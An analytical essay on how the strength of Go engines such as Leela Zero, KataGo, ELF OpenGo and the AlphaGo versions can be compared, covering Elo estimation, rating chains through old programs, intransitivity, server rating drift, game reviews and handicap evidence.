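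Each sampled Leela Zero network first played about 45 games against every other sampled network fewer than 35 versions away. This gave the ratings many overlapping comparisons, whereas the project's own rating curve depended on a single chain of promotion matches. KataGo and ELF then played opponents drawn at random with probability proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the player's chance of winning according to the ratings so far. This favored close matches, since $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even match, 0.09 when one side should win 90% of the time and 0.01 when it should win 99%.

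Close games say more about a rating gap than lopsided ones, and $p(1-p)$ measures by how much. After $n$ games between two players, the standard error of the Elo difference is approximately

$$\frac{400/\ln 10}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}} \approx \frac{174}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

After a hundred games, the estimated gap between two equal players therefore has an error of about 35 points. The error grows to 58 points when one side should win 90% of games and to 175 when it should win 99%. Wu's program updated its estimates of $p$ as results came in and used them to steer each network towards opponents of about its own strength.

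After about 21,000 games, Wu calculated all the ratings together, choosing the values that made the results most likely. Each network's rating depends on its games against many opponents, so one lucky match has little effect on it. The method still assumes that playing strength is transitive, and if it isn't, more games can't correct the resulting error.

KataGo finished slightly above ELF, while Leela Zero's last few networks were well above both. But equal visits favoured Leela Zero's 40-block networks, which used twice as much computation as the others' 20-block networks, so the results are weak evidence of which program would win on the same machine. Wu warned on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm where he worked, that the resulting chart probably depicts Leela Zero "quite over-favorably".

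KataGo and ELF have networks of the same depth, so comparing them is much cleaner. Wu ran three more 400-game matches, with both programs running on the same V100 graphics card and ELF using Facebook's own engine.

| Search per move | KataGo's wins in 400 games | KataGo's lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides 1,600 playouts | 239 | 69 ± 36 |
| Both sides 9 seconds; ELF in batches of 16 | 246 | 81 ± 36 |
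| Both sides 7.5 seconds; ELF in batches of 32 | 254 | 96 ± 37 |

At 9 seconds a move, ELF searched 16,000 playouts, ten times as many as in the first match. The larger batches let it search the same number in 7.5 seconds. KataGo's lead hardly changed. The highest and lowest results differ by 27 points, no more than chance would produce, and KataGo led by about 80 points, give or take 20, over the three matches combined.

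That lead is real but fragile. A user who played the two engines at 20 seconds a move saw ELF win. Wu, who posts on the forum as lightvector, replied in *A new run of KataGo released* that settings and hardware could easily change an engine's speed by a factor of two, which is worth more than 100 points. Owners of different graphics cards could therefore reasonably disagree about which engine was stronger.

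The results for June 2019 are consistent. According to KataGo's project history, the final network of the second run was about as strong as Leela Zero #200 at equal visits. Comparing both engines with ELF gives nearly the same result. KataGo beat ELF by 69 Elo points at 1,600 playouts and Leela Zero #204 beat ELF by about 100, a difference well within the error of those matches. Adding and subtracting Elo differences seems to work for these three engines, at least over gaps this small.

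### KataGo's 2020 run

KataGo's third run began in December 2019. Its developers rated the new and old networks together, using a few tens of thousands of games played at 1,200 visits a move. On this scale, the final network of June 2019 has 908 points, and ELF's final model should be a little below that.

| Training day | Network | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 15 blocks | 512 |
| 15.5 | 20 blocks | 959 |
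| 35.5 | 20 blocks | 1,269 |
| 47 | 40 blocks | 1,406 |
| 64.5 | 30 blocks | 1,524 |
| 117 | 40 blocks | 1,687 |
| 157 | 20 blocks | 1,645 |
| 157 | 40 blocks | 1,919 |

According to the project, the new run passed the old one after 12 to 14 days. At that point it was also level with ELF or slightly ahead.

The date when KataGo matched Leela Zero is less certain, because Leela Zero's networks were not in this pool. From scattered tests under different conditions, KataGo's developers guessed that Leela Zero #272 would have between 1,250 and 1,450 points. KataGo's networks reached 1,250 at about day 34 and 1,450 at about day 53. The low end looks more likely. If #200 was about level with the 908-point network and each later network gained five points, as extensive tests in 2019 suggested, #272 would have about 1,270 points. KataGo would then have matched it at equal visits after roughly 35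 days of training.

By early 2020, KataGo was clearly ahead of Leela Zero at equal time. *KataGo V1.3*, the thread in which Wu (lightvector) announced the release, reports a match that Vargo ran between KataGo's 20-block network from day 35.5 and Leela Zero #261. KataGo won 30–10. With only forty games, its lead could be anywhere from about 60 to 330 Elo points. Wu's announcement suggests that some users had found the two engines roughly even until then, so KataGo probably overtook Leela Zero at equal time within a few weeks of this release.

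Vargo also tried KataGo's small 15-block network against ELF's final model. KataGo won 24–13 with 3,200 visits each and 32–8 at nearly equal time. These results are surprising because KataGo's project history describes the same network as almost matching ELF. Vargo discarded three of the 40 games in the first match because they were exact copies of others, which suggests that the engines kept returning to the same openings. If one engine played a repeated opening badly, it would lose several games through the same mistake, and the score of a 40-game match could be misleading.

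By June 2020 KataGo and Leela Zero were no longer close in strength. KataGo's best network had 1,919 points, about 470 to 670 more than the guessed rating for Leela Zero and 1,011 more than KataGo's own network of a year before. Network size explains only part of that year's gain, because the final 20-block network was 737 points above the 20-block network of June 2019. The largest gaps are the least exact, and KataGo's developers warn that even between two KataGo networks, a 400-point lead might not mean exactly ten wins for each loss.

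### Ratings on the engines-only server

The Computer Go Server (CGOS), where only programs play, could in principle have tracked all the engines on one scale for years. According to *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020), games on the full board have had a limit of 15 minutes since 2016, and the old program GNU Go, fixed at 1,800, anchors the ratings.

In January 2021 ELF's final model, searching 800 playouts a move, was rated 3,686 on the CGOS server, and the highest-rated entry, a 40-block KataGo, was rated 4,762. The server does not equalise hardware or visits, and ELF's rating depended heavily on which games were counted, so the gap of 1,076 is weaker confirmation of KataGo's own figures than it looks. Coulom (2021), in *CGOS rating has drifted a lot*, suspected that strong programs were losing on time to weak ones and that this was distorting the scale. Hiroshi Yamashita, who ran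 the server, recalculated the rating list twice.

| Games included | Number of games | ELF's final model | Top entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 731,369 | 3,686 | 4,762 (KataGo) |
| Without losses on time | 721,122 | 4,005 | 5,245 (black_hole) |
| Also without games between related programs | 592,249 | 3,855 | 4,958 (black_hole) |

ELF's rating rose 319 points solely because Yamashita removed 1.4% of the games. The last list is particularly unsuitable for comparing ELF with Leela Zero, because Yamashita counted them as related programs and removed all games between them.

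Comparisons across years are less reliable. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, reconnected a version with the same network and hardware as one from three years earlier, and it got 3,618 points where the old entry had 4,065. Yamashita (2021), in *CGOS source on github*, suggested that this happened because the server had gone through three eras, dominated by the program Zen, then Leela Zero, then KataGo, with too few games between programs of different eras to keep their ratings comparable. Coulom concluded that the server's all-time ranking was "a bit meaningless".

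In the same discussion, Wu said that for certain pairs of engines, as many as 30% of games might enter the flying dagger, an extremely complicated corner opening, where one engine would consistently choose a losing line. This problem also affects private matches. Adding a little randomness often doesn't help, because the engines weight their chosen moves too heavily. Ladders cause similar upsets. Crazy Stone, searching only 15 playouts a move, beat a late Leela Zero network twice with nearly the same ladder. Wu proposed starting games from a large sample of positions from professional games, with each engine playing each position once with each colour, as is common in computer chess.

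These faults have little effect on the ranking of the engines, since the long matches and Wu's tournament produced the same order without the CGOS data. They matter more for extending the results to AlphaGo, which played in none of these games. Almost every useful comparison here involves ELF's final model, so estimating its strength relative to one version of AlphaGo would also give estimates for Leela Zero and KataGo. Wu thought AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master would probably have been vulnerable to the flying dagger too. If so, the result of even a direct match might have depended partly on which engine played it first.

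## Indirect links from AlphaGo to the open engines

AlphaGo never played the open engines, but DeepMind's programs played some old programs that anyone can still run, and an open engine can review AlphaGo's published games. Rating comparisons through the old programs are very imprecise. One of them gives three ratings for the same copy of AlphaZero that differ by as much as 639 Elo points. The game reviews are better evidence that open engines surpassed AlphaGo Lee, but they provide little evidence about AlphaGo Master or AlphaGo Zero.

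### A chain through GNU Go and Pachi

For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues needed to know how strong a private copy of AlphaZero was. Other researchers had used the copy in an experiment. It searched 800 playouts a move and had never played KataGo or a human. Its makers told Wang's team that they had used DeepMind's original code and the full 800,000 training steps, so it should be about as strong as the real AlphaZero.

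Schmid and colleagues had already rated this copy in 2021 alongside GNU Go and Pachi, two old programs whose approximate ranks among human amateurs are known. That leaves the step from amateur ranks to the professional scale of Go Ratings. Wang and colleagues made it with the ratings of the European Go Federation, which predict that player A beats player B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{3300-G_A}{3300-G_B}\right)^7}$$

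where $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the two players' European ratings. In Elo terms, this gives A a lead of

$$D = 2800\,\log_{10}\frac{3300-G_B}{3300-G_A}$$

Ilya Shikshin, Europe's top professional, links the two human scales because he had ratings on both, 2,830 on the European scale and 2,979 on Go Ratings. Wang and colleagues rated Pachi with 10,000 playouts at 2,200 on the European scale, so the formula gives Shikshin a lead of 1,034 Elo points over Pachi. The AlphaZero copy led the same Pachi by 1,868, so it should be 834 points above Shikshin, at 3,813 on Go Ratings.

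| Starting program | Assumed European rating | Shikshin's lead over it | AlphaZero copy's lead over it | Copy's rating on the professional scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachi, 10,000 playouts | 2,200 | 1,034 | 1,868 | 3,813 |
| Pachi, 100,000 playouts | 2,400 | 790 | 1,230 | 3,419 |
| GNU Go | 1,050 | 1,904 | 2,099 | 3,174 |

The world's top human player was rated 3,845 at the time. Depending on the starting program, the copy was rated either 3,813, almost level with that player, or 3,174, around 300th in the world. A player with the higher of those two ratings should beat one with the lower in about 97.5% of games.

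The disagreement comes entirely from the amateur end of the chain. On the human scale, Pachi at 10,000 playouts is 870 points stronger than GNU Go and should lose to it about once in 150 games. The ratings from computer games put the gap at only 231 points, which means losing one game in five. The gap between the two settings of Pachi is instead larger in the computer ratings, at 638 points compared with 244 on the human scale, so multiplying one scale by a constant could not correct both mismatches.

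Wang and colleagues distrust the 3,813 figure because it is derived from such a large gap. The 3,419 figure is uncertain because they found no public rating for Pachi at 100,000 playouts and assumed it was at most a 4-dan amateur. If Pachi was weaker than that, the copy's rating should be lower too.

### From AlphaZero to AlphaGo Lee

Because the three results disagreed so much, Wang and colleagues tried a fourth indirect comparison, through AlphaGo Lee. This comparison starts from the same AlphaZero copy at 16,000 playouts a move, which Schmid and colleagues rated 3,139 points above GNU Go.

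AlphaZero's 60–40 win over AlphaGo Zero 3-day is worth 70 points, which puts AlphaGo Zero 3-day 3,069 points above GNU Go. Wang and colleagues read that version's rating off DeepMind's graph as about 4,500, which is 761 above AlphaGo Lee's 3,739, so AlphaGo Lee is 2,308 points above GNU Go. The 4–1 match result puts Lee Sedol 240 points lower, at 2,068. By this estimate, the 800-playout copy, at 2,099, is slightly stronger than Lee Sedol.

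The result depends on which reading of the graph is used. With the other published reading, 4,884, the gap between AlphaGo Zero 3-day and AlphaGo Lee grows from 761 to 1,145 points, and everything below that gap in the chain drops by 384.

| | AlphaGo Zero 3-day read as 4,500 | Read as 4,884 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee above GNU Go | 2,308 | 1,924 |
| AlphaGo Lee compared with the 800-playout copy | 209 stronger | 175 weaker |
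| The copy compared with Lee Sedol | 31 stronger | 415 stronger |

So the chain can't even establish whether AlphaGo Lee was stronger than AlphaZero at 800 playouts. The higher reading comes from the AlphaZero preprint. Silver and colleagues report that its ratings are based on one-second games among AlphaZero's successive training networks, with AlphaGo Lee as the baseline. Such ratings are prone to self-play inflation, which makes the higher reading less reliable.

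Several other steps are weak. AlphaZero played its 100 games against AlphaGo Zero 3-day at a minute a move, or roughly 960,000 playouts, and Wang and colleagues applied the resulting 70-point lead at 16,000 playouts. This has some support, because the rating gaps between KataGo's networks stay about the same as the search grows. The last step is much weaker. AlphaGo Lee's place in the chain is based on one second a move, while its match against Lee Sedol allowed two hours a side, and a human with one second a move would be far weaker than usual. The 4–1 score alone is compatible with a range of rating gaps more than 1,000 points wide.

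GNU Go also extends the chain to an open engine, because the Computer Go Server fixes GNU Go's rating at 1,800. If the two sources used comparable versions of GNU Go, AlphaGo Lee would be rated 4,108 on the server's scale under the first reading and 3,724 under the second. ELF OpenGo's final model, at 800 playouts, was rated between 3,686 and 4,005, depending on which games Yamashita counted. ELF could therefore be anywhere from 422 points weaker than AlphaGo Lee to 281 points stronger.

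KataGo's 4,762 on the same server is 654 points above even the higher figure for AlphaGo Lee. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who thinks KataGo had passed it by January 2021. But the server once gave an unchanged copy of Crazy Stone two ratings 447 points apart, so the margin isn't as comfortable as it looks. (Wang and colleagues rated KataGo itself by another route, through ELF's games with professionals.)

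### Why long chains fail

A gap of 2,099 points means that GNU Go should beat the AlphaZero copy about once in 177,000 games, which is too rare to measure directly. Pachi is stronger than GNU Go, but it is still 1,230 points below the copy. By the error formula for match results, measuring that gap with a standard error of 50 points would take about 14,400 games.

A program halfway between the two would greatly reduce the number of games needed, to about 900 for each half of the gap, or 1,800 in total. This is why people build chains. If Elo differences were additive, longer chains of more closely matched opponents would be the right design.

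Intermediate programs reduce only the random error. Ten links with a random error of 30 points each give a total error of about 95 points, because some of the errors cancel. If every link is off by 20 points in the same direction, the errors add up to 200 points.

Elo differences add up only if the results around every triangle of players are consistent. For players A, B and C, with $p_{AB}$ the chance that A beats B, the condition is

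$$\log\frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}}+\log\frac{p_{BC}}{p_{CB}}+\log\frac{p_{CA}}{p_{AC}}=0$$

Results involving DeepMind's own programs contradict the assumption that if program A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) uses results for seven early variants of AlphaGo and the commercial program Zen. A variant with only the value network, which estimates who is winning, beat a variant with only the policy network, which proposes moves, in 70% of games. The policy variant beat Zen in 100% of games, but Zen beat the value variant in 60%.

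Even if the 100% was lucky and the true figure was only 90%, adding the two leads would put the value variant 529 Elo points above Zen. Its expected win rate would then be 95%, but it won only 40% of the games. Under ordinary Elo ratings fitted to all eight programs, the higher-rated program lost most of its games in two of these three pairings.

Balduzzi and colleagues fixed this with an extended rating that gives each player two extra numbers to capture rock-paper-scissors effects. It picked the right favourite every time. But the extra numbers must also be calculated from game results, so the method can't make up for the lack of games between AlphaGo and KataGo.

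This may matter less for strong, complete programs. Those AlphaGo variants lacked parts of the full system, and some researchers argue that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) describes the same problem among small Leela Zero networks on a 7-by-7 board, but attributes it mainly to the board size. Among Leela Zero, ELF and KataGo in 2019, sums of Elo differences agreed to within about 30 points.

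Those engines were close in strength and built on the same method, whereas the chain from GNU Go crosses more than 2,000 points and several kinds of program. The chain also relies on adding up rating margins. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are often transitive, meaning the better player is favoured against everyone below, but that the margins still don't add up. A rating calculated by adding them would then be wrong even if the order of strength were right.

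Adding near-copies of one player to a rating pool can also quickly make Elo's predictions worse, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows, and most Go rating pools consist largely of successive versions of a few programs. In an extreme case of intransitivity, Wang and colleagues trained a program that beats KataGo in more than 97% of games but loses to ordinary amateurs.

### Reviewing the games against Lee Sedol

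A reviewer can study AlphaGo's games without using the old programs. The reviewer loads a game into Leela Zero or KataGo, looks for positions where the engine ranks a different move above AlphaGo's, and follows the suggested continuations to judge which move is better.

In September 2020 wineandgolover asked in *Bot strength* whether anyone had a convincing way to rank KataGo against the AlphaGo versions. Uberdude answered that Leela Zero and KataGo, even with only tens of thousands of playouts, were stronger than AlphaGo Lee had been in its match, but admitted having no "solid proof". Uberdude relied mainly on a personal review of the games, in which the engines' alternative moves came with sequences that seemed convincing.

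A convincing sequence of moves is better evidence than a number alone, because a strong human can check whether it works. But it can show only that a particular AlphaGo move was a mistake. Go players often find mistakes in the games of much stronger players, especially with an engine and unlimited time, and AlphaGo Lee might have avoided a mistake it made under a clock if it had searched longer.

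An engine that would make the same mistake as AlphaGo won't detect it in a review. Lee Sedol's wedge, move 78 of the fourth game, doesn't work if Black answers correctly, but AlphaGo Lee answered incorrectly and lost. An early 10-block Leela Zero network made the same mistake even with a million playouts, so a review by that network would have missed the most consequential error of the match.

### DeepMind's teaching tool

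Some of this evidence comes from a stronger version of AlphaGo instead of an open engine. In December 2017, DeepMind published a teaching tool with AlphaGo's evaluations of about 6,000 common openings. The tool draws on 231,000 human games and 75 games AlphaGo played against people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Learn Go tips from Google DeepMind's champion AI, AlphaGo* (2017).

pookpooi (2017), in *AlphaGo Teach discussion (Go Tool from DeepMind)*, relays the details. AlphaGo spent about ten minutes and 10 million simulations on each evaluation, and played 20 more moves from each opening. The result covers some 370,000 positions. The version is AlphaGo Master, because the timetable for the *Nature* paper kept DeepMind from using AlphaGo Zero.

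Uberdude used the tool to check a move from the second Lee Sedol game. AlphaGo Lee had played a peep, a move that threatens to cut two stones apart, in the middle of a standard corner sequence. Both the tool and Leela Zero evaluated the peep as an overplay that would have turned out badly if Lee had resisted.

AlphaGo Master's agreement with Leela Zero is better evidence than Leela Zero's evaluation alone, because Master was far stronger than AlphaGo Lee by DeepMind's account and had no connection with Leela Zero's training. Where the two AlphaGo versions differ on a position and Leela Zero's evaluation matches Master's, Leela Zero at least evaluates that position better than AlphaGo Lee did.

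However, one position chosen after the fact is weak evidence. A proper test would take every opening position where Master's evaluation contradicts AlphaGo Lee's choice and count how often an open engine agrees with Master. The tool contains enough material for a small version of that test. It would still cover only openings, and because each evaluation used 10 million simulations, it couldn't show what Master would have chosen at match speed. In another thread, Uberdude wondered whether Master might also have made embarrassing ladder mistakes at 3,000 playouts.

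### Points lost per move

KataGo estimates the final score as well as the winner, so it can put a number on every move it reviews. For a player's $m$ moves in a game, the average loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\left[S(\text{best move}_t)-S(\text{move played}_t)\right]$$

where $S$ is the final margin KataGo expects after a move. *PGD* (2022), a dataset of professional games that includes 1,375 by Lee Sedol, provides the ingredients. KataGo searched 100 simulations for each move and repeated the search with 1,000 if the move had shifted the win rate by more than 10% or the score by more than 5 points. The whole job took about 25 days on one graphics card.

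Measuring AlphaGo's games against people this way would take very little computing by comparison, but no published study seems to have done it. Such a study would be less informative than it sounds, because the formula treats KataGo's preferred move as perfect. If AlphaGo Lee found a better move that KataGo underrated, the formula would record a loss for AlphaGo Lee. If KataGo reviewed its own games at the same settings, the formula would record almost no loss, however strong or weak KataGo was.

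Because KataGo is evaluating a comparison that includes itself, we should expect it to find a positive loss for AlphaGo whichever program is stronger. Using KataGo to score AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Master and top professionals would be more useful. If it ranked them in the order that their match results imply, its evaluations would deserve some trust up to that level, although this still wouldn't prove that KataGo was the stronger player.

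AlphaGo's slack play when ahead would also distort the result. It maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin, so a measure based on points would count its safe moves as errors. Measuring lost win probability avoids this, but gives little weight to mistakes made after the game is decided.

Perfect play is the only unbiased standard for judging the engines. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tests KataGo against exact solutions of Go endgames. It also cites a cautionary example from the board game awari, where two top programs that people had assumed to be nearly perfect chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. But exact solutions exist only for the very end of a Go game, where AlphaGo was most likely to be giving up points by design.

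### Matching AlphaGo Zero's moves

Such comparisons can also be circular in AlphaGo's favour. In late 2019 a user called SHKD19 selected 40 moves from AlphaGo Zero's published self-play games and checked whether Leela Zero, ELF, PhoenixGo, MiniGo and KataGo would choose them (*Comparison of AlphaGo Zero and Modern Zero Algorithms*). Older networks often matched AlphaGo Zero better than newer ones.

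A member called jann replied that treating AlphaGo Zero's moves as the right answers can't show whether it is stronger, and suggested checking how well the engines predict one another's moves as a control. Another member, xela, suggested that newer engines might have disagreed with AlphaGo Zero because they had become stronger than it. The test can't distinguish this from the possibility that they disagreed because they were weaker.

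For one of the 40 moves, Leela Zero hadn't considered AlphaGo Zero's choice at all, but when jlt put it on the board, the engine evaluated it as 0.3% better than its own. Missing a move worth almost the same as the alternative is practically no evidence about how strong an engine is.

Wu added that AlphaGo Zero may have used far more playouts in those games than the engines got in the test, though he hadn't verified it. He wrote that engines do change their choice of move in very long searches, sometimes to one that got no playouts early on.

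AlphaGo Zero's games are also a poor sample. In RobertJasiek's thread *Different Quality of Play between Current AI and AlphaGo 0*, jann pointed out that DeepMind had selected them by hand, which could account for some of the brilliant moves. Bill Spight called them scientifically useless for that reason. DeepMind published all of the games against Lee Sedol and all of Master's online games, so those don't have this problem.

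These games produced little agreement. In the same thread, Jann mentioned seeing claims in Leela Zero's chat channel that most engines at the time, including Leela Zero and MiniGo, had already reached AlphaGo Zero's level, but doubted that Leela Zero was close.

### The hanging connection

Uberdude's remaining argument is about a habit that AlphaGo and Leela Zero both lost. In one very common corner opening, Black has to protect a point where White could cut. Black can fill the point (the solid connection) or place a stone nearby so that a cutting stone could be captured at once (the hanging connection).

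*Change in joseki choice* (Uberdude, 2019) reports that early versions of AlphaGo tended to choose the hanging connection and later versions the solid one, and that Leela Zero changed in the same way. The solid connection leaves Black with a severe follow-up in the corner, so White usually has to respond. The follow-up after the hanging connection is milder, so White can play elsewhere. AlphaGo Lee still used the hanging connection against Lee Sedol, which would place it at an earlier stage of development than the Leela Zero of July 2019.

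AlphaGo Lee may have favored the hanging connection because it learned partly from human games. Dave Sigaty found 1,049 games up to 2016 with the hanging connection in this position and 704 with the solid one. But Leela Zero never trained on human games, so imitation can't explain why it went through the same phase. This makes the parallel more persuasive than a shared preference alone would be.

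The human game results add little. Black won 46% of games with the hanging connection and 49% with the solid one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The argument depends on strong programs developing along roughly the same path. Spight doubted that they must, and suggested in RobertJasiek's thread that Leela Zero might have "climbed the wrong hill". In Jann's experience, repeated training runs with identical settings usually end up about equally strong, but small differences in method can have surprisingly large effects. Opening choices also differ between strong versions. 361points' *AlphaGo Zero Patterns* describes a corner position where AlphaGo Master usually connects solidly and AlphaGo Zero tends to play an attachment, a move directly against an enemy stone.

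At best, the change in Leela Zero's openings suggests that it had passed AlphaGo Lee by the middle of 2019. The stronger versions of AlphaGo had already switched to the solid connection, so the change can't mean that the top engines had overtaken those versions too, a possibility Kirby raised in *How strong is Leela Zero compared to AlphaGo?*

In a sceptical reply, the only one with an estimate, moha guessed that FineArt, a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent, was about as strong as AlphaGo Master and that Leela Zero might be a stone or so weaker. Moha based this on impressions of FineArt's results against professionals and added that such speculation means little unless the hardware is specified.

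### The judgement of KataGo's author

Wu was unusually well placed to judge this evidence. A later commenter quotes him as saying in 2020 that KataGo was "very likely" to be "much stronger than AlphaGo Lee" and was probably stronger than AlphaGo Zero. In the quotation, Wu doesn't specify which version of AlphaGo Zero he meant.

Wu made a bolder claim about AlphaGo Lee in an interview that autumn, NetEase's *丈夫贵兼济,岂独善一身*. He said that with KataGo's code, a single RTX 2080 Ti graphics card and a few months, a person should be able to train an engine from nothing to "strong human professional levels or maybe even beyond", which he described as the level AlphaGo Lee had reached. But he was talking about how little computing power training had come to require, and "strong human professional" is a lower standard than beating Lee Sedol 4–1.

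A member in *Bot strength* (2020) thought KataGo had very likely passed the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero on equal hardware, because KataGo's network receives information about ladders and liberties (the empty points next to a group of stones) that AlphaGo Zero had to work out for itself. KataGo also learns from the score, not just from who won. Wang and colleagues, writing about the much later networks of the public run, also expected KataGo to be stronger, if anything, because of its long training and four years of improvements in algorithms.

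The open engines' own ratings give the judgement some support. KataGo's best network of June 2020 was about 1,000 points above ELF OpenGo's final model. ELF's developers argued that it was comparable to the 3-day version of AlphaGo Zero. If so, KataGo would also have passed the 40-day version, which the two graph readings put only about 300 to 700 points above the 3-day version. But nobody has tested the comparison between ELF and AlphaGo Zero, and most of the 1,000 points come from games among KataGo's own networks. The conclusion that KataGo passed AlphaGo Lee is much safer, because it would hold even if either figure were off by several hundred points.

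## Professional players and online servers as yardsticks

AlphaGo and the open engines both beat some of the world's best human players. Professionals are more useful than GNU Go for comparing them, because professionals are much closer to AlphaGo in strength. But the engines won nearly every game, so it is unclear how much stronger they were than the professionals.

### Clean sweeps

In 2018, Facebook arranged the best-documented match between an open engine and professionals, using a prototype of ELF OpenGo. Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeong-hun and Choi Cheol-han, then ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world, each played five games against it. They had no time limit, and Tian and colleagues offered them significant extra money for beating the program. ELF ran on one V100 graphics card and took 50 seconds a move, enough for about 80,000 playouts. It could not search during its opponent's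 turn.

ELF won all 20 games. Its estimated chance of winning sometimes fell sharply, which Tian and colleagues took as a sign of weaknesses in areas such as ladders, but the professionals couldn't keep their advantage.

The method that put AlphaGo Zero 3-day at least 607 Elo points ahead of AlphaGo Lee can also be applied to ELF's 20 straight wins. A player who wins 86.1% of games would win 20 in a row 5% of the time, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on ELF's lead is the Elo equivalent of that win rate, 317 points. The table gives bounds calculated the same way for AlphaGo's matches, using the full binomial formula for the 4–1 score.

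| Program | Opponents | Score | Smallest lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol | 4–1 | −113 |
| AlphaGo Master | Professionals online | 60–0 | +516 |
| AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie | 3–0 | −94 |
| ELF prototype | Four professionals | 20–0 | +317 |

The negative figures mean that a program slightly weaker than its human opponent could have produced the results of the short matches. AlphaGo Master's +516 is higher than ELF's +317 only because Master played three times as many games, so the difference isn't evidence that Master was stronger. Master's online games were also fast, which usually favors a program over a person.

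Sweeps provide very little evidence of how far a program's strength exceeds these minimums. A program 600 points stronger than its opponents would win 20 straight games 54% of the time, and one 1,500 points stronger would do so 99.6% of the time. ELF's result is consistent with either lead. Proving a lead of 1,000 points would take about 950 straight wins.

AlphaGo Lee's 4–1 record against professionals, compared with ELF's 20–0, is only weak evidence that ELF was stronger. If both programs had the same chance of losing each game, the one loss in their 25 combined games would fall among AlphaGo Lee's five 20% of the time. The difference could therefore easily be luck, even before allowing for different opponents and time limits.

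### A rating from ELF's sweep

To estimate a rating for ELF, Wang and colleagues assumed that the prototype, at 80,000 playouts a move, would win at least 90% of its games against the strongest human of 2022. That was Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world with 3,845 points on Go Ratings. They added 400 points for this assumed advantage, which gave ELF a rating of at least 4,245.

DeepMind's scale is also anchored to human players, so Wang and colleagues consider the two scales broadly similar. If the scales match, the estimate puts ELF's prototype at least 500 points above AlphaGo Lee. The low end of the estimate is about 600 points below AlphaGo Master, but the estimate has no upper limit, so it doesn't establish which of those two is stronger.

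The 90% figure is higher than the evidence supports, as Wang and colleagues admit in a footnote. Their lower bound on ELF's win rate, from a stricter two-sided calculation, is 83%, or a lead of 277 points. That bound applies to ELF's four opponents as they played in 2018, not to Shin as he played in 2022. Shin's five losses to ELF, taken alone, prove only that ELF was at least 34 points stronger than he was in 2018.

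If the four opponents averaged 3,500, close to Lee Sedol's rating in 2016, the sweep would prove only that ELF's rating was at least 3,817. That is more than 400 points below Wang and colleagues' figure of 4,245 and barely above AlphaGo Lee's 3,739. ELF was probably stronger than this minimum, but using 4,245 to argue that an open engine had passed AlphaGo Lee by spring 2018 means relying mostly on the assumed 90%.

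### What handicap stones can measure

Handicap games avoid this ceiling because the weaker side can take more stones until it wins half the games. In a two-stone game, Black starts with two stones on the board and White moves first. The extra stone is worth about 12 points. White also gives up komi, the roughly 6 points it normally gets for moving second. Black's head start is therefore about 18 points, or one and a half stones.

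Converting stones to Elo is harder. In *Strength as error distribution*, a Life in 19x19 thread from April 2020, a member called gennan used KataGo's own estimates. KataGo gave Black a 44% chance of winning from an empty board and a 6.2% chance if Black passed on the first move. A pass wastes one stone, so at KataGo's level a stone was worth

$$400\left[\log_{10}\frac{0.44}{0.56}-\log_{10}\frac{0.062}{0.938}\right]\approx 430 \text{ Elo points}$$

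Wu replied that these estimates reflect KataGo's training games, which use only a few hundred visits a move, and that a stone would probably be worth more in an ordinary match.

A stone is also worth more between stronger players, because they make smaller mistakes and are less likely to lose a lead. Gennan fitted a curve to European amateur ranks and DeepMind's ratings. On that curve, a stone is worth about 100 Elo points between 1-dan and 3-dan amateurs, but about 740 between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master. Ordinary human results support only the lower part of the curve.

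Another complication is that giving a handicap takes a skill that games without one barely test. An engine trained only on even games has little practice at recovering from a large early deficit. Wu trained KataGo for this with games in which one side searched more than the other. This added about 250 Elo points in handicap games against opponents such as Leela, Pascutto's earlier program, but hardly affected its results in even games. A later change for games in which KataGo receives stones raised its score in some test matches from 25% to 75%.

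Wu estimated that differences in such training could shift a three-stone match between two engines by 400 to 700 points without changing their strength in even games. Gennan answered that this might amount to only half a stone at AlphaGo Master's level. That is still a large error when comparing two programs that may be one stone apart.

### Was KataGo at AlphaGo Lee's level in 2020?

Gennan's curve led to a surprisingly low estimate for KataGo, putting it level with AlphaGo Lee and the best human players. The estimate drew on handicap games with Yeonwoo, a Korean 1-dan professional who makes YouTube videos. Those games suggested that KataGo was about three stones stronger than her.

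Wu strongly disagreed. According to Wu, Leela Zero and KataGo already had networks that could reliably beat professionals in even games, and both had at least quadrupled their training computation since then. Wu estimated that each doubling added very roughly 300 Elo points, and so found it hard to see how KataGo could be only as strong as AlphaGo Lee.

Wu preferred to estimate Leela Zero's strength from AlphaGo Zero's. Leela Zero had played about 19 million training games, compared with 29 million for AlphaGo Zero 40-day, and had used much the same method. After allowing for early bugs and smaller networks, Wu put Leela Zero one to two doublings behind AlphaGo Zero. At 300 points per doubling, Leela Zero would be rated between 4,585 and 4,885 on DeepMind's scale, close to AlphaGo Master's 4,858. Wu thought KataGo was 50 to 200 points stronger than Leela Zero.

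Like the earlier estimate from 11.4 million training games, this one assumes that the two programs learned at about the same rate. But Wu also pointed to games on Go servers in which Leela Zero and KataGo beat professionals while giving them handicap stones, often on hardware perhaps a tenth as powerful as AlphaGo Master's. Based on these games and on reviewing professional games, Wu judged that both engines could probably match Master's 60–0 run, except for an occasional loss through a ladder or another blind spot, but doubted that AlphaGo Lee could have matched it.

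Wins with a handicap are much stronger evidence than wins in even games. A systematic count of those server games could have raised the 317-point minimum considerably, but Wu gave no scores.

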